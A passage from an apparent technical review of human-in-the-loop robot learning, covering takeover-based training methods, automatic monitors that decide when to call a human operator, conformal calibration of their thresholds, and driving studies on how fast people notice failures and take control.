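| Unscrewing a cap (ReF-HIL) | 77% | 2% | 37% | 100% |
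| Fitting a gear (ReF-HIL) | 38% | 7% | 10% | 95% |
| Inserting a plug (ReF-HIL) | 5% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Routing two cables (ReF-HIL) | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Pressing a bell (OHP-RL) | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing a ball (OHP-RL) | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Moving a sandbag (OHP-RL) | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

HIL-SERL did worse than imitation on every task in the first trial and better on every task in the second. It came close to its original success rate only on the bell task. Training time may explain part of the difference, because ReF-HIL is designed for short sessions and reached 90 per cent success in 18 to 63 minutes, whereas HIL-SERL's own experiments took at least an hour per task. Each team also adapted its competitors' methods to its own robot and probably knew its own method best. Luo, Wang and colleagues report variation between batches of test runs, not between repeated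 training runs, so an unlucky training run could have lowered a score considerably.

The results still weaken the general claim that reinforcement learning makes better use of takeovers than imitation. A controller can outperform the operator only after its value estimates are accurate enough to identify better actions, and until then copying the operator may work better.

ReF-HIL tries to shorten that period. It learns a reference action and its value from successful human runs, and penalises the critic for rating that action below that value. It also rates the robot's actions just before a takeover below the reference, and draws a "fence" around actions similar to the human's. The controller can choose whichever action inside the fence has the highest estimated value. For actions outside the fence, the value falls with distance from the reference action, which pushes the controller back.

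An experiment with the cable task tested the cap on imitation. After about 70 minutes, the normal version succeeded 90 per cent of the time. A version with an added penalty for departing from the reference action, even inside the fence, reached 45 per cent. A controller trained to imitate the successful human runs reached 65 per cent. In one successful run, the robot finished the task in 57 steps, while the fastest of the 20 human demonstrations took 61. These comparisons rest on one training run each, and Luo, Wang and colleagues selected the 57-step run for analysis. Still, the comparison between robot and human data is more direct than in most of these trials.

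The fence doesn't always help. Removing it lowered success on the cable task by 18 percentage points but raised success on the gear task from 95 to 100 per cent. On the gear task, the fence may have kept the controller too close to inconsistent human corrections.

### Corrections that are themselves flawed

OHP-RL treats a takeover as a preference: the human's action a_H was better than the action a_R that the controller proposed. Besides ordinary reinforcement learning, it trains the controller's current action a to reduce

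g(s) · (‖a − a_H‖ − ‖a − a_R‖)

which moves it towards the human's action and away from the rejected one. The weight g(s) depends on whether the critic still considers the human's action better than the controller's. Its target is σ(Q(s, a_H) − Q(s, a)), where σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the human's action has a value of 0.8 and the controller's 0.3, the target is 0.62. If the controller improves until the values are the other way round, it is 0.38. The human's influence shrinks but doesn't disappear.

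Mo and colleagues then changed what the operator did on the sandbag task. Takeovers normally brought the robot close to the path it should follow, but now they only moved it away from danger. SiLRI's success rate fell from 66 to 30 per cent and OHP-RL's from 68 to 52 per cent. This test matters for operators who take over to prevent harm, because someone who swerves away from a pedestrian is trying to avoid a collision, not to show the best route.

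A takeover can also start badly. *ROVE* (2026) studied a humanoid robot that an operator controls through motion capture. Even skilled operators at first hesitated or pulled the robot's hands back while they adapted to its posture. A controller trained with HG-DAgger learned this behaviour and performed worse than one trained only on demonstrations.

ROVE separates each takeover into an adaptation stage and a recovery stage, and places a penalty of −500 at the boundary between them. The penalty keeps the value of the later success from spreading back to the operator's hesitation in the adaptation stage. When the value function is trained, the squared error gets a weight of 0.7 if an outcome is better than the estimate and 0.3 if it is worse, so the estimate reflects what a good recovery can achieve rather than the average of good and bad ones.

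After three rounds of training, ROVE's success rate rose from 45 to 80 per cent at erasing a whiteboard and from 57 to 87 per cent at putting bread in a toaster. ROVE also did better on average than its version of RECAP, which labelled all corrections after the adaptation stage as positive. The evidence for the exact position of the penalty is weaker. Moving it to the start of the takeover, with everything else unchanged, lowered success from 65 to 50 per cent, but with 20 test runs that is a difference of only three successes.

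### Reliability and safety

Most of these trials measure reliability, meaning whether the robot completes its task, rather than safety. A robot can fail safely by running out of time, as π∗0.6 did in most of its failures at box assembly. A robot can also complete its task in a dangerous way. In the bell task, for example, Mo and colleagues found that a controller trained without preferences often risked knocking the bell over by moving sideways close to it, because the reward depended only on pressing the bell.

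The rewards don't separate harmless failures from harmful ones either. RECAP gives the same penalty to every failed attempt at a task, whether the robot was too slow or spilled the coffee. ReF-HIL lets the operator mark a state as unrecoverable and assigns it the value

F_h = −c · (1 + γ + … + γ^(h−1))

where c is the cost of one step and h is the number of steps ahead. This is exactly what the robot would lose by standing still for h steps. It is a sensible value for a dropped plug, but as a penalty for injuring someone it would be far too small.

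The workspaces also limited what could go wrong. HIL-SERL requires a low-level control program that is safe even when the learner tries random actions. In tasks with contact, this program makes the arm yield like a spring and limits how far its target position can run ahead of its actual one, which restricts the force the arm can apply, whatever the controller has learned. On the humanoid, the supervisor pauses the robot while the operator gets into position, before handing over control. Neither the force limit nor the pause would prevent an imminent collision in a car.

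HIL-SERL's perfect scores over 100 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. At 5.4 seconds per run, that could mean 20 failures in an hour of continuous work. Luo, Dong and colleagues leave the safety of exploring under supervision to future research.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, measured harm by counting failures that a person has to put right, such as a robot breaking a fragile object, in three tasks on a real arm. Their system predicts whether the controller's next few actions will cause such a failure and, if the risk is too high, switches to a separate recovery controller. It reduced these failures by 73 per cent during training and improved task performance by 11 per cent. The switch is automatic, so the trial doesn't show what a human operator would have prevented. The system also needed recorded examples of failures to learn to predict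 them.

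## Experiments on automatic monitors that decide when to hand over

In most of the robot trials, one person watched one machine from start to finish. An automatic monitor could let one person look after several machines by calling for help only when a controller seems about to fail. It must call early enough for the operator to prevent harm, but not too often. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) points out that every call interrupts the operator's other work, and that switching control takes time even if the correction is short.

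### Why most alarms are false

Danger is rare when a controller works reasonably well, so even an accurate monitor mostly raises false alarms. Suppose that one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, and that the monitor detects 99 per cent of dangerous moments but also raises an alarm in 1 per cent of safe ones. In 10,000 moments, the expected numbers are:

- true alarms: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
- false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 = 99.99

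That is about 100 false alarms for every true one. At the landing drone's rate of 10.5 actions a second, the operator would get a false alarm about every ten seconds and a true one about every 16 minutes.

For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. One way to reduce it is to require two alarms in a row. If errors at successive moments were independent, two false alarms in a row would occur in only 1 in 10,000 safe moments, and the monitor would still catch 98 per cent of dangers that last long enough. But a reflection that causes a false alarm in one camera image is usually still there in the next. *VLA Handover* (2026) describes the trade-off in changing the threshold for a monitor that hands control to a larger model instead of a person. A more sensitive threshold catches more failures and leaves more time to respond, but also causes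 more unnecessary handovers.

### Signals and thresholds

A common warning signal is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of controllers trained on different samples of the same data. These controllers tend to choose similar actions where the data clearly show what to do, and different ones elsewhere. HG-DAgger used such an ensemble. According to *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, Kelly and colleagues set a threshold at the average disagreement before the driver's corrections but never used it to call the driver.

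Other monitors measure novelty, or how much a state differs from the training data. Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, tested one called RND-DAgger, which sets its threshold at twice the average novelty score of the training data. But a familiar state can still be dangerous. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, give the example of moving an eating utensil close to a person's mouth, which requires precision however often the robot has done it. They also criticise monitors that predict how far the controller's action is from the operator's, because a large difference may be harmless while the gripper is moving through empty space.

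FIRE instead trains a classifier to distinguish the controller's actions from the human's, including those the human took during past takeovers. The classifier scores each action between 0 and 1, and the robot stops and asks for help after β consecutive scores below 0.5. β rises when the operator considers an alarm false and falls when the operator has to stop the robot without an alarm. *ASkDAgger* also uses human feedback to adjust its threshold, for example to maintain a chosen detection rate. FIRE suits only slow tasks in which stopping is safe, and the operator still has to watch to report the failures it misses.

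### A budget for calls

ThriftyDAgger combines novelty with an estimate of risk. Its novelty score is the variance of the actions that an ensemble proposes. For risk, a network learns Q(s, a), the discounted probability that the controller will reach its goal after taking action a in state s. Then

risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

Because of the discount, slow progress also counts as risk. The monitor calls the operator if either score exceeds its threshold.

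The program sets each of these thresholds from a budget that the operator chooses, such as calls in 1 per cent of time steps. With that budget, each threshold is the value exceeded by 1 per cent of the scores in previously visited states. This limits how often the monitor calls, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor detects any particular share of failures. The budget applies to each threshold separately. In the main simulation, novelty triggered calls in 1.15 per cent of steps and risk in 0.79 per cent, so the total was nearly twice the budget.

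In that simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Each interactive method started from 30 demonstrations and then ran for 10,000 steps with help from a human. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger call the human when they predict a large difference between the human's action and the controller's.

| Method | Takeovers per episode in training | Human actions per episode in training | Success without help | Success with help |
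|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 24 of 100 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.9 | 20 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.5 | 13 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.5 | 20 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.8 | 35 | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 1.0 | 8 | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.9 | 44 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best controller, but the human supplied more than twice as many actions per episode as with HG-DAgger, which may explain part of the gain. The two methods were closer on a real surgical robot that routed a cable around four pegs, where ThriftyDAgger's controller succeeded in 12 of 15 runs without human help and HG-DAgger's succeeded in 10 of 15.

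The stronger evidence that the monitor saves work comes from a study in which ten people each supervised three simulated robots. Participants played a card-matching game between calls from the automatic monitors, but could not play with HG-DAgger because they had to watch all three robots. In 350 time steps, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 with either LazyDAgger or HG-DAgger, and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. Participants found 33 pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger, 21 with LazyDAgger, and 18 with SafeDAgger.

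Hoque and colleagues define the operator's burden as

burden = C · (L + I)

where C is the number of takeovers, L is the time lost in switching control and I is the average number of human actions per takeover. In the user study, SafeDAgger required 22.1 takeovers and 234 human actions in total, and ThriftyDAgger 7.9 takeovers and 179 actions. If each switch costs ten steps, the burdens are 455 and 258 steps, so most of the saving comes from fewer interruptions. Even with ThriftyDAgger, three robots kept a person busy for about half of the time steps.

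### When to return control

A monitor also has to decide when the controller can safely resume control. ThriftyDAgger returns control when the controller's action is close to the human's and the estimated risk is below its median in previously visited states. With a 1 per cent budget, the monitor calls the operator only when risk is in the top 1 per cent. The gap between the two risk thresholds stops control from switching back and forth.

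AutoIntervene, which Tang and Zhi tested on a two-armed robot, measures how well past runs support the controller's next movement. It works as follows:

1. The program stores camera images from the training runs with the 40 actions that followed each one.
2. During operation, it finds the stored images most similar to the current view and compares the actions that followed them with the controller's next 40 planned actions.
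3. It calls the operator if the images or the actions match too poorly in two consecutive checks, which take place five times a second.
4. While the operator steers, the controller keeps proposing movements without carrying them out. Control returns after two consecutive proposals have enough support.

While the controller is acting, the program searches only slightly ahead in the 16 best-matching stored runs, so that it doesn't confuse similar-looking stages of the task. During a takeover, it searches all the stored runs, because the operator may have completed part of the task.

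The program sets the thresholds from six demonstrations kept out of training, and recalculates them whenever the controller changes. Control passes to the operator only if image similarity falls below the 5th percentile of scores on these demonstrations or the difference between actions rises above the 95th. The thresholds for returning control are stricter, at the 30th and 70th percentiles.

The table gives averages over seven tasks, with 25 test runs per task. Both takeover methods had two rounds of retraining.

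| Training data | Success without help | Additional human control per task |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 30.9% | – |
| Ten more demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 seconds |
| Takeovers timed by the operator | 68.6% | 180 seconds |
| Takeovers timed by AutoIntervene | 80.0% | 123 seconds |

AutoIntervene did better than manual timing on five of the seven tasks. Tang and Zhi think operators often kept control after the robot had recovered, which added data on situations the controller could already handle. The last column counts the time people spent steering, not the time they spent watching or waiting.

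Tang and Zhi also tested the handovers on a task in which the robot opens a box. They moved the box by five centimetres in ten runs and left it alone in ten others. AutoIntervene called the operator every time the box moved and never raised a false alarm. LazyDAgger detected 40 per cent of the failures and raised false alarms in 80 per cent of the undisturbed runs, while RND-DAgger detected 80 per cent and raised false alarms in 90 per cent. Ten undisturbed runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about a quarter for AutoIntervene. An alarm also counted as correct if it came up to three seconds after the gripper had missed the lid, which would be too late for a car about to hit someone.

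### Automating the corrections

*UniIntervene++* also automates most of the corrections. Its intervention agent repeatedly chooses whether to leave the controller in charge, run a program that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, or run a task-specific program that can reopen the gripper or repeat a grasp. The agent learns the value of each choice from task rewards, minus a penalty for using either program. It regularly leaves the controller unassisted for a while to measure how much the controller has improved.

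In five tasks on a real arm, the trained controllers succeeded in 89.7 per cent of runs, compared with 83.7 per cent for HIL-SERL. During training, a human controlled the robot for 0.77 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for HIL-SERL, but two assistance programs controlled it for another 55 per cent. Without the task-specific program, the controllers never succeeded in either of the two tasks used to test its contribution.

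The human took over mostly when the untrained controller was about to do something unsafe. In the USB insertion task, the human steered for about 17 seconds of the 29 minutes of training. Somebody still had to be ready to take over for the whole session, because the agent learns from task rewards, which don't measure physical harm. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, similarly argues that ThriftyDAgger cannot replace physical safety mechanisms because it estimates the risk of failing the task, not of hurting someone.

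### Showing the operator the next movement

A preview of the controller's planned movement can help an operator who is already watching step in sooner. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PHIL, a headset system that draws this plan in the real workspace. The operator holds a trigger to take over, still sees what the controller would do, and lets go when the plan looks acceptable. Cai and colleagues had earlier used a similar preview in simulated driving.

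The preview covers 1.5 seconds and updates every half second. The robot starts each new plan immediately, so the operator gets no warning of an error at the start of a plan unless the previous plan also showed it. If the operator takes 0.8 seconds to respond, as in the Pong experiment, they can prevent only errors in the last 0.7 seconds of the preview.

PHIL trains the controller to prefer the movement that followed the human's takeover to the one it had planned. With five episodes of corrections in each condition, one type of controller succeeded in an average of 70.3 per cent of runs when trained with PHIL, and 44.0 per cent when trained with HG-DAgger without a preview. For a larger pretrained model, the figures were 76.9 and 57.8 per cent. Both the preview and the training method differ in these comparisons. The next table shows their separate effects, averaged over four tasks with few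 demonstrations. The mixed data came from two episodes with a preview and three without.

| Training method | Corrections without preview | Corrections with preview | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| PHIL | 31% | 54% | 12% |

The preview made little difference to HG-DAgger, so most of PHIL's advantage came from combining early corrections with its own training method. Mixed data made PHIL much worse but HG-DAgger only slightly worse. Controllers trained on corrections made with a preview made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements. Jiang and colleagues expect the preview to make watching less tiring, but they did not measure the operator's workload in their comparisons. The preview also needs an operator's full attention, so by itself it doesn't let one person supervise more robots.

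### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting a threshold with a known error rate. In one common version, the program takes the highest warning score from each of N recorded runs and sorts these N numbers. If a new run comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1. It therefore exceeds the k-th smallest recorded score with probability at most ε if

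k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs and an error rate of 5 per cent. This gives k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest score in any of those runs.

Calibrating a monitor only on successful runs can limit false alarms but not missed failures. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates its monitor this way, and notes that the false-alarm guarantee doesn't strictly hold once sensors drift, hardware wears or operators change their behaviour.

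To limit missed failures, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, calibrate on failures instead. A person watches the controller and stops each run when it becomes unsafe. In the simplest version, the monitor then raises an alarm in any state close enough to one where the person stopped a run. For new runs of the same controller,

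P(no alarm | the run becomes unsafe) ≤ ε

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, not for every set. It doesn't ensure any time for a handover, because the alarm may come only in the state where the person would have stopped the run. Guaranteeing a low miss rate also requires many recorded failures, because the limit on that rate, ε, can't be smaller than 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of recorded failures. With the 25 failures in the drone simulations, the lowest possible limit is 3.8 per cent, and a limit of 0.1 per cent would require 999 failures.

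None of these guarantees automatically holds after the controller changes. A new controller reaches different states, so its runs no longer come from the same source as the calibration runs. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states that a threshold calibrated for one policy is not directly valid for the next. If engineers retrain the controller after calibrating a monitor, the monitor's error rate has no guaranteed limit until they recalibrate on new runs. AutoIntervene recalibrates each round, but on the same six expert demonstrations, so its percentages are not guaranteed error rates for the new controller's runs.

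A monitor can also invalidate its own calibration by changing what the robot does, so *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) claims a guaranteed false-alarm rate only when its monitor observes without affecting control. The paper also reports that a threshold set for one group of tasks, where 10 per cent of scores should exceed it, was too low for another, where 39 per cent did.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, show how a guarantee can carry over to a new controller if engineers can limit the effect of the update. In their example, a car keeps a safety margin around a pedestrian's predicted path. Let q be the margin calibrated for the old controller, Δ the largest change in the car's commands, and β the most that a unit change in commands can move the pedestrian. A valid margin for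 the new controller is

q + β · Δ

If q is 1.2 metres and the update can move the pedestrian by at most 0.2 metres, the new margin is 1.4 metres. Engineers must know β, which is hard to establish for a network that steers from camera images. The method's formula also requires at least 600 runs for each calibration to limit failures to 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The guarantee covers the car's planned path, not the timing of a call to an operator.

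ConformalDAgger, from *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* by Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), draws an interval around the controller's action and keeps adjusting its width during operation. A miss occurs when the human's action falls outside the interval. With a target of 10 per cent misses, each miss widens the interval by 0.9 of a step and each hit narrows it by 0.1, so the adjustments balance at one miss in ten. This long-run average holds even if the controller changes, but it doesn't limit misses in any particular round. The robot calls for help when the interval exceeds a width that Zhao and colleagues set by hand, so the guarantee doesn't cover missed dangers either.

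In a simulated test of ConformalDAgger, the human's goal changed after five rounds. The human's share of control then rose from about 20 to 60 per cent with ConformalDAgger, but only to about 30 per cent with an ensemble monitor. The human's action still fell outside ConformalDAgger's interval up to 40 per cent of the time. When the robot's starting position changed instead, the two monitors performed about equally well.

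*Reward-DAgger* uses a progress model that doesn't depend on the current controller, in order to avoid recalibration. The model can still be wrong in situations that were not in its training data.

### Dangers in unseen states

A false alarm wastes time, but a missed danger can cause irreparable harm. The controller is most likely to need help in states it has not seen, and engineers have the fewest examples of those states for testing the monitor. Hoque and colleagues trust their risk estimate only near states in its training data, and rely on the novelty score elsewhere. But that score can also fail, because the controllers in an ensemble learn from the same data and can all choose the same wrong action.

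In Tang and Zhi's test with the displaced box, a version of AutoIntervene that ignored image similarity missed every failure because the controller kept proposing familiar movements, which would have been right if the box had still been in its usual place. Feldman and colleagues' monitor flags states similar to past failures, so it can miss a new kind of failure. They also tried raising an alarm whenever a state was far from all known safe ones, but this caused many false alarms because harmless new starting positions were also far from the recorded runs.

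An overall detection rate can hide this weakness. Suppose a monitor detects 99 per cent of dangers in familiar states and 60 per cent in unseen ones. Its overall rate is about 95 per cent in a test where 90 per cent of the dangers arise in familiar states, but only about 68 per cent in operation if 20 per cent do. Operator feedback, as in FIRE, can correct the threshold only if somebody notices the missed dangers, which is less likely once the operator relies on the monitor and stops watching.

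## Experiments on how well people notice danger and take control

Whether operators spot a danger themselves or respond to a monitor's alert, they must notice that something is wrong, decide what to do, take the controls and stabilise the machine before it is too late to avoid a catastrophe. Most measurements of these stages come from partly automated cars, whose drivers supervise a controller much as these operators do.

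### The time budget of a takeover

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards an obstacle that its controller has missed. The driver takes 2.5 seconds to notice, decide and reach the brake, and the car covers 20 × 2.5 = 50 metres meanwhile. If full braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs another 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The driver must therefore start responding at least 75 metres away. If the driver takes one second longer from that distance, only 5 metres remain for braking, and the car hits the obstacle at almost 18 metres per second.

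The driver has to see the obstacle and also realise that the controller won't brake for it. A working controller that brakes gently, at 2.5 metres per second squared, would start braking 80 metres from the obstacle. Until then, it behaves exactly like one that has missed the obstacle, so a driver who waits to see whether the car brakes has only a quarter of a second to spare.

The danger can also keep growing after the driver has taken over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied recordings from real roads, including 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when its driving assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers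 braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The drop doesn't mean that the drivers made things worse. The gap keeps shrinking until the brakes have removed the difference in speed, so a time budget that ends when the driver touches the brake is too short.

### Takeovers after an alarm

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. They defined take-over time as the time from an alarm or a critical event to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. It averaged 2.72 seconds, but averages under different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table shows how much various conditions changed the average in comparisons within the same study.

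| Condition | Change in takeover time | Change in distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s | +27 m |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s | +27 m |
| Looking at another task without holding anything | +0.29 s | +6 m |
| Being able to anticipate the alarm | −0.54 s | −11 m |
| Alarm instead of no alarm | −0.58 s | −12 m |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | −20 m |

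Drivers who have more time to take over take longer partly by choice, because they check their mirrors or adjust their position before steering. A long takeover time can therefore be a sign of care. Some of the studies found fast responses with severe braking or steering, so a very short takeover time can be a sign of danger.

Average response times also hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. If half of all drivers respond within 2.5 seconds but one in a hundred needs 6 seconds, that driver travels 120 metres at 20 metres per second before responding. Some participants never responded, and the averages exclude them. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and likewise found that a minority of drivers need much longer than average. They recommend predicting each driver's takeover time and adding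 a buffer. The buffer should not be too long, because drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm.

Experiments often give drivers more warning than real cars do. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), simulator participants doing a memory task while travelling at 100 km/h got an alarm 7 seconds, or about 194 metres, before a collision. In the real-vehicle tests of *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars gave the alarm only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before they left their lane, which is almost certainly too late for a driver who relies on the alarm to respond in time.

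### Takeovers without an alarm

In human-gated control, the operator has to start the takeover without a prompt, and there is much less evidence about this case. Of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected, only 34 came from conditions without an alarm. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Awareness to Intent* that silent failures, which trigger no alarm, are probably more common than requested takeovers in cars that require constant supervision.

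Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, tested silent failures in a driving simulator. Participants watched an automated car go round a bend for 15 seconds at a time. At some point the steering became slightly or severely wrong, and they took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. Let F be the time the car would have taken to leave the road if nobody had responded. On average, the time still left when the driver took over was

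0.33 + 0.36 × F seconds

When F was 3 seconds, drivers took over after about 1.6 seconds, with 1.4 seconds left. When F was 5 seconds, they took over after 2.9 seconds, with 2.1 seconds left. They responded faster to severe failures but still had less time left.

The car left the road in only nine trials, or 0.25 per cent, but every trial contained a steering error and the participants knew that their task was to catch it. An added listening task cut their margin by about 0.1 seconds and made their timing more variable. Even without this task, responses varied more between one person's trials than between people, so choosing the best operators would remove only part of the variation. Mole and colleagues also used their results to simulate plausible failures on real roads, and the simulations predicted many unsafe outcomes.

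Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, found much worse performance. They drove two production cars on a winding road and recorded how the assistance let the cars drift out of their lane in tight curves. The warning appeared only after the car had crossed the centre line. They then reproduced this in a simulator with oncoming traffic. All 32 participants ended up in the oncoming lane. They took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to react by steering, compared with the 0.6 to 1.2 seconds that accident investigators expect of a surprised driver who is already steering. Part of the difference was the time they needed to put their hands back on the wheel.

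In a second test, the car braked hard for no reason, and the driver had to press the accelerator to override it. Twenty-five of the 32 participants failed to do so, although half had received the kind of information found in a car's manual. Pressing the accelerator during sudden braking goes against a driver's habits, so this failure may have more to do with deciding what to do than with attention.

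Surprise probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, but the failures also differed in how much time they left to react. An operator who trains a robot for an hour and expects mistakes resembles Mole and colleagues' participants, while someone whose car has driven well for months is closer to Paula and colleagues' drivers.

A display can help drivers notice a silent failure. Wang, He and colleagues tested windscreen displays with 48 drivers, who each experienced six silent failures. One display drew boxes around the objects that the car had detected, so a pedestrian without a box was a warning sign. Another drew the car's planned path, which might run straight through a pedestrian. The boxes most improved situation awareness (perceiving and understanding the surroundings and predicting what will happen next), while the planned path most improved trust. The statistical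 analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by improving situation awareness. The study tested four display conditions by day and by night, with only about six drivers in each combination.

### Watching for rare failures

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who automate a process leave the human with tasks, such as monitoring, that automation makes harder. Citing wartime and post-war research on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Adding an alarm doesn't remove the problem, because somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails.

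Later work supports the decline but not a sharp limit at half an hour. According to *Underload on the Road*, a study of partly automated driving, performance on such tasks falls mainly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, a study with air traffic controllers, cites a 15 per cent fall in detection over 30 minutes. For an operator who at first notices 95 per cent of dangers, that fall would raise the share of missed dangers from one in twenty to about one in five.

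The decline does not appear in every experiment. In *Mind the road*, a driving simulation study, neither time nor automation had a significant overall effect on how fast people responded to hazards. Responses did slow slightly over time when the car was partly automated, but stayed fairly stable when people drove themselves. Responding to hazards was a separate task, which may have kept participants more alert than ordinary supervision would.

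An operator can also be awake and watching the machine without knowing what it is doing. Psychologists call this being out of the loop. To test it, they had an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions, partly or fully take over a navigation task. When the system failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. How much control they had kept before the failure made a large difference. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) therefore examined intermediate levels of automation, which keep the operator involved by dividing the task between human and machine.

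Bainbridge explains this loss of awareness by noting that people who control a process by hand continually work out what it will do next, and that they need time to build up this understanding. Some plant operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over within seconds must decide with far less information.

### How automation weakens its own backup

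Bainbridge's other main argument is that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how strongly and when to act. An operator who was once expert but has only watched for months may push the process past its target, correct too far in the other direction and make it swing back and forth. The operator may then struggle to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from the corrections. Since people take over mainly when something has gone wrong, they need more skill than usual despite having had less practice.

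The argument rests on comparisons of experienced and inexperienced plant operators, not on measurements of the same people before and after automation. The driving experiments support it only indirectly. Drivers were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first, which shows that recent practice helps, but they may also have been less surprised.

As learning from intervention improves a controller, the operator gets less practice at taking over. In Gu and colleagues' screwdriver task, the operator steered for less than a minute in the whole session. Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. One proposed remedy is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift. With a learned controller, those periods would also provide new demonstrations.

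Practice can't make people fast enough for every failure. Bainbridge writes that failures which develop within a few seconds and without warning require a reliable automatic response. She adds that engineers should not build the plant if they can't provide this response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### When the operator's hand and the robot's differ

Transferring control can itself cause an accident. A robot hand may be gripping a drill while the operator's hand is open. If the robot immediately copies the operator's pose, it opens its fingers and drops the drill. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, call this a gesture jump. They tested a remedy on a 56-joint robot with two arms and two five-fingered hands. The operator wears gloves that record finger movements and starts a takeover with a foot pedal.

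Their program copies the operator's movement since the takeover began, not the operator's pose. If v is the position of a fingertip relative to the wrist and t₀ is the moment of takeover, the program looks for joint angles that make

v_robot(t) − v_robot(t₀) ≈ v_human(t) − v_human(t₀)

after adjusting for the different sizes of the hands. At t₀ both sides are zero, so the robot keeps its grip until the operator moves. Other terms prevent the fingers from colliding and help them pinch small objects. The table compares this method with copying the operator's pose directly.

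| Measure | Copying the pose | Copying the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in joint commands, holding a bread clip | 0.0438 | 0.000068 |
| Jump in joint commands, holding a drill | 0.0275 | 0.000265 |
| Failed grasps in ten trials of moving small parts | 8 | 1 |
| Average time to move the parts | 52.9 s | 42.8 s |
| Trials in which the operator worked the drill's trigger | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The jump shrank by 99.8 per cent with the bread clip and 99.0 per cent with the drill. This evidence is strong because the difference is large and follows directly from the design. The results for grasping and speed are less certain because they come from only two operators with five trials each. One operator saved about 16 seconds and the other about 4. Pressing the trigger became slightly harder because the robot's fingers no longer matched the operator's exactly.

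Li and colleagues also trained controllers on an hour of corrections made with their method. These controllers scored 19 per cent higher on average than controllers trained on an extra hour of demonstrations. The comparison supports the use of corrections, but it doesn't show that smoother transfers improve learning, because no controller was trained on corrections with gesture jumps. Ai and colleagues instead avoid the mismatch with motorised arms that keep the operator's hands in the right position before the takeover.

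### Remote operators and network delay

A remote operator sees the road after a delay, and the operator's commands take more time to reach the vehicle. In the road-vehicle trials of *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), a 4G network took about 300 milliseconds to carry information to the operator and 100 milliseconds to carry commands back. At 20 metres per second, a vehicle travels 8 metres in those 0.4 seconds. The researchers also tested command delays of up to 500 milliseconds, which would raise the distance to 16 metres. The driver in the earlier example would then have to start responding 91 metres from the obstacle instead of 75.

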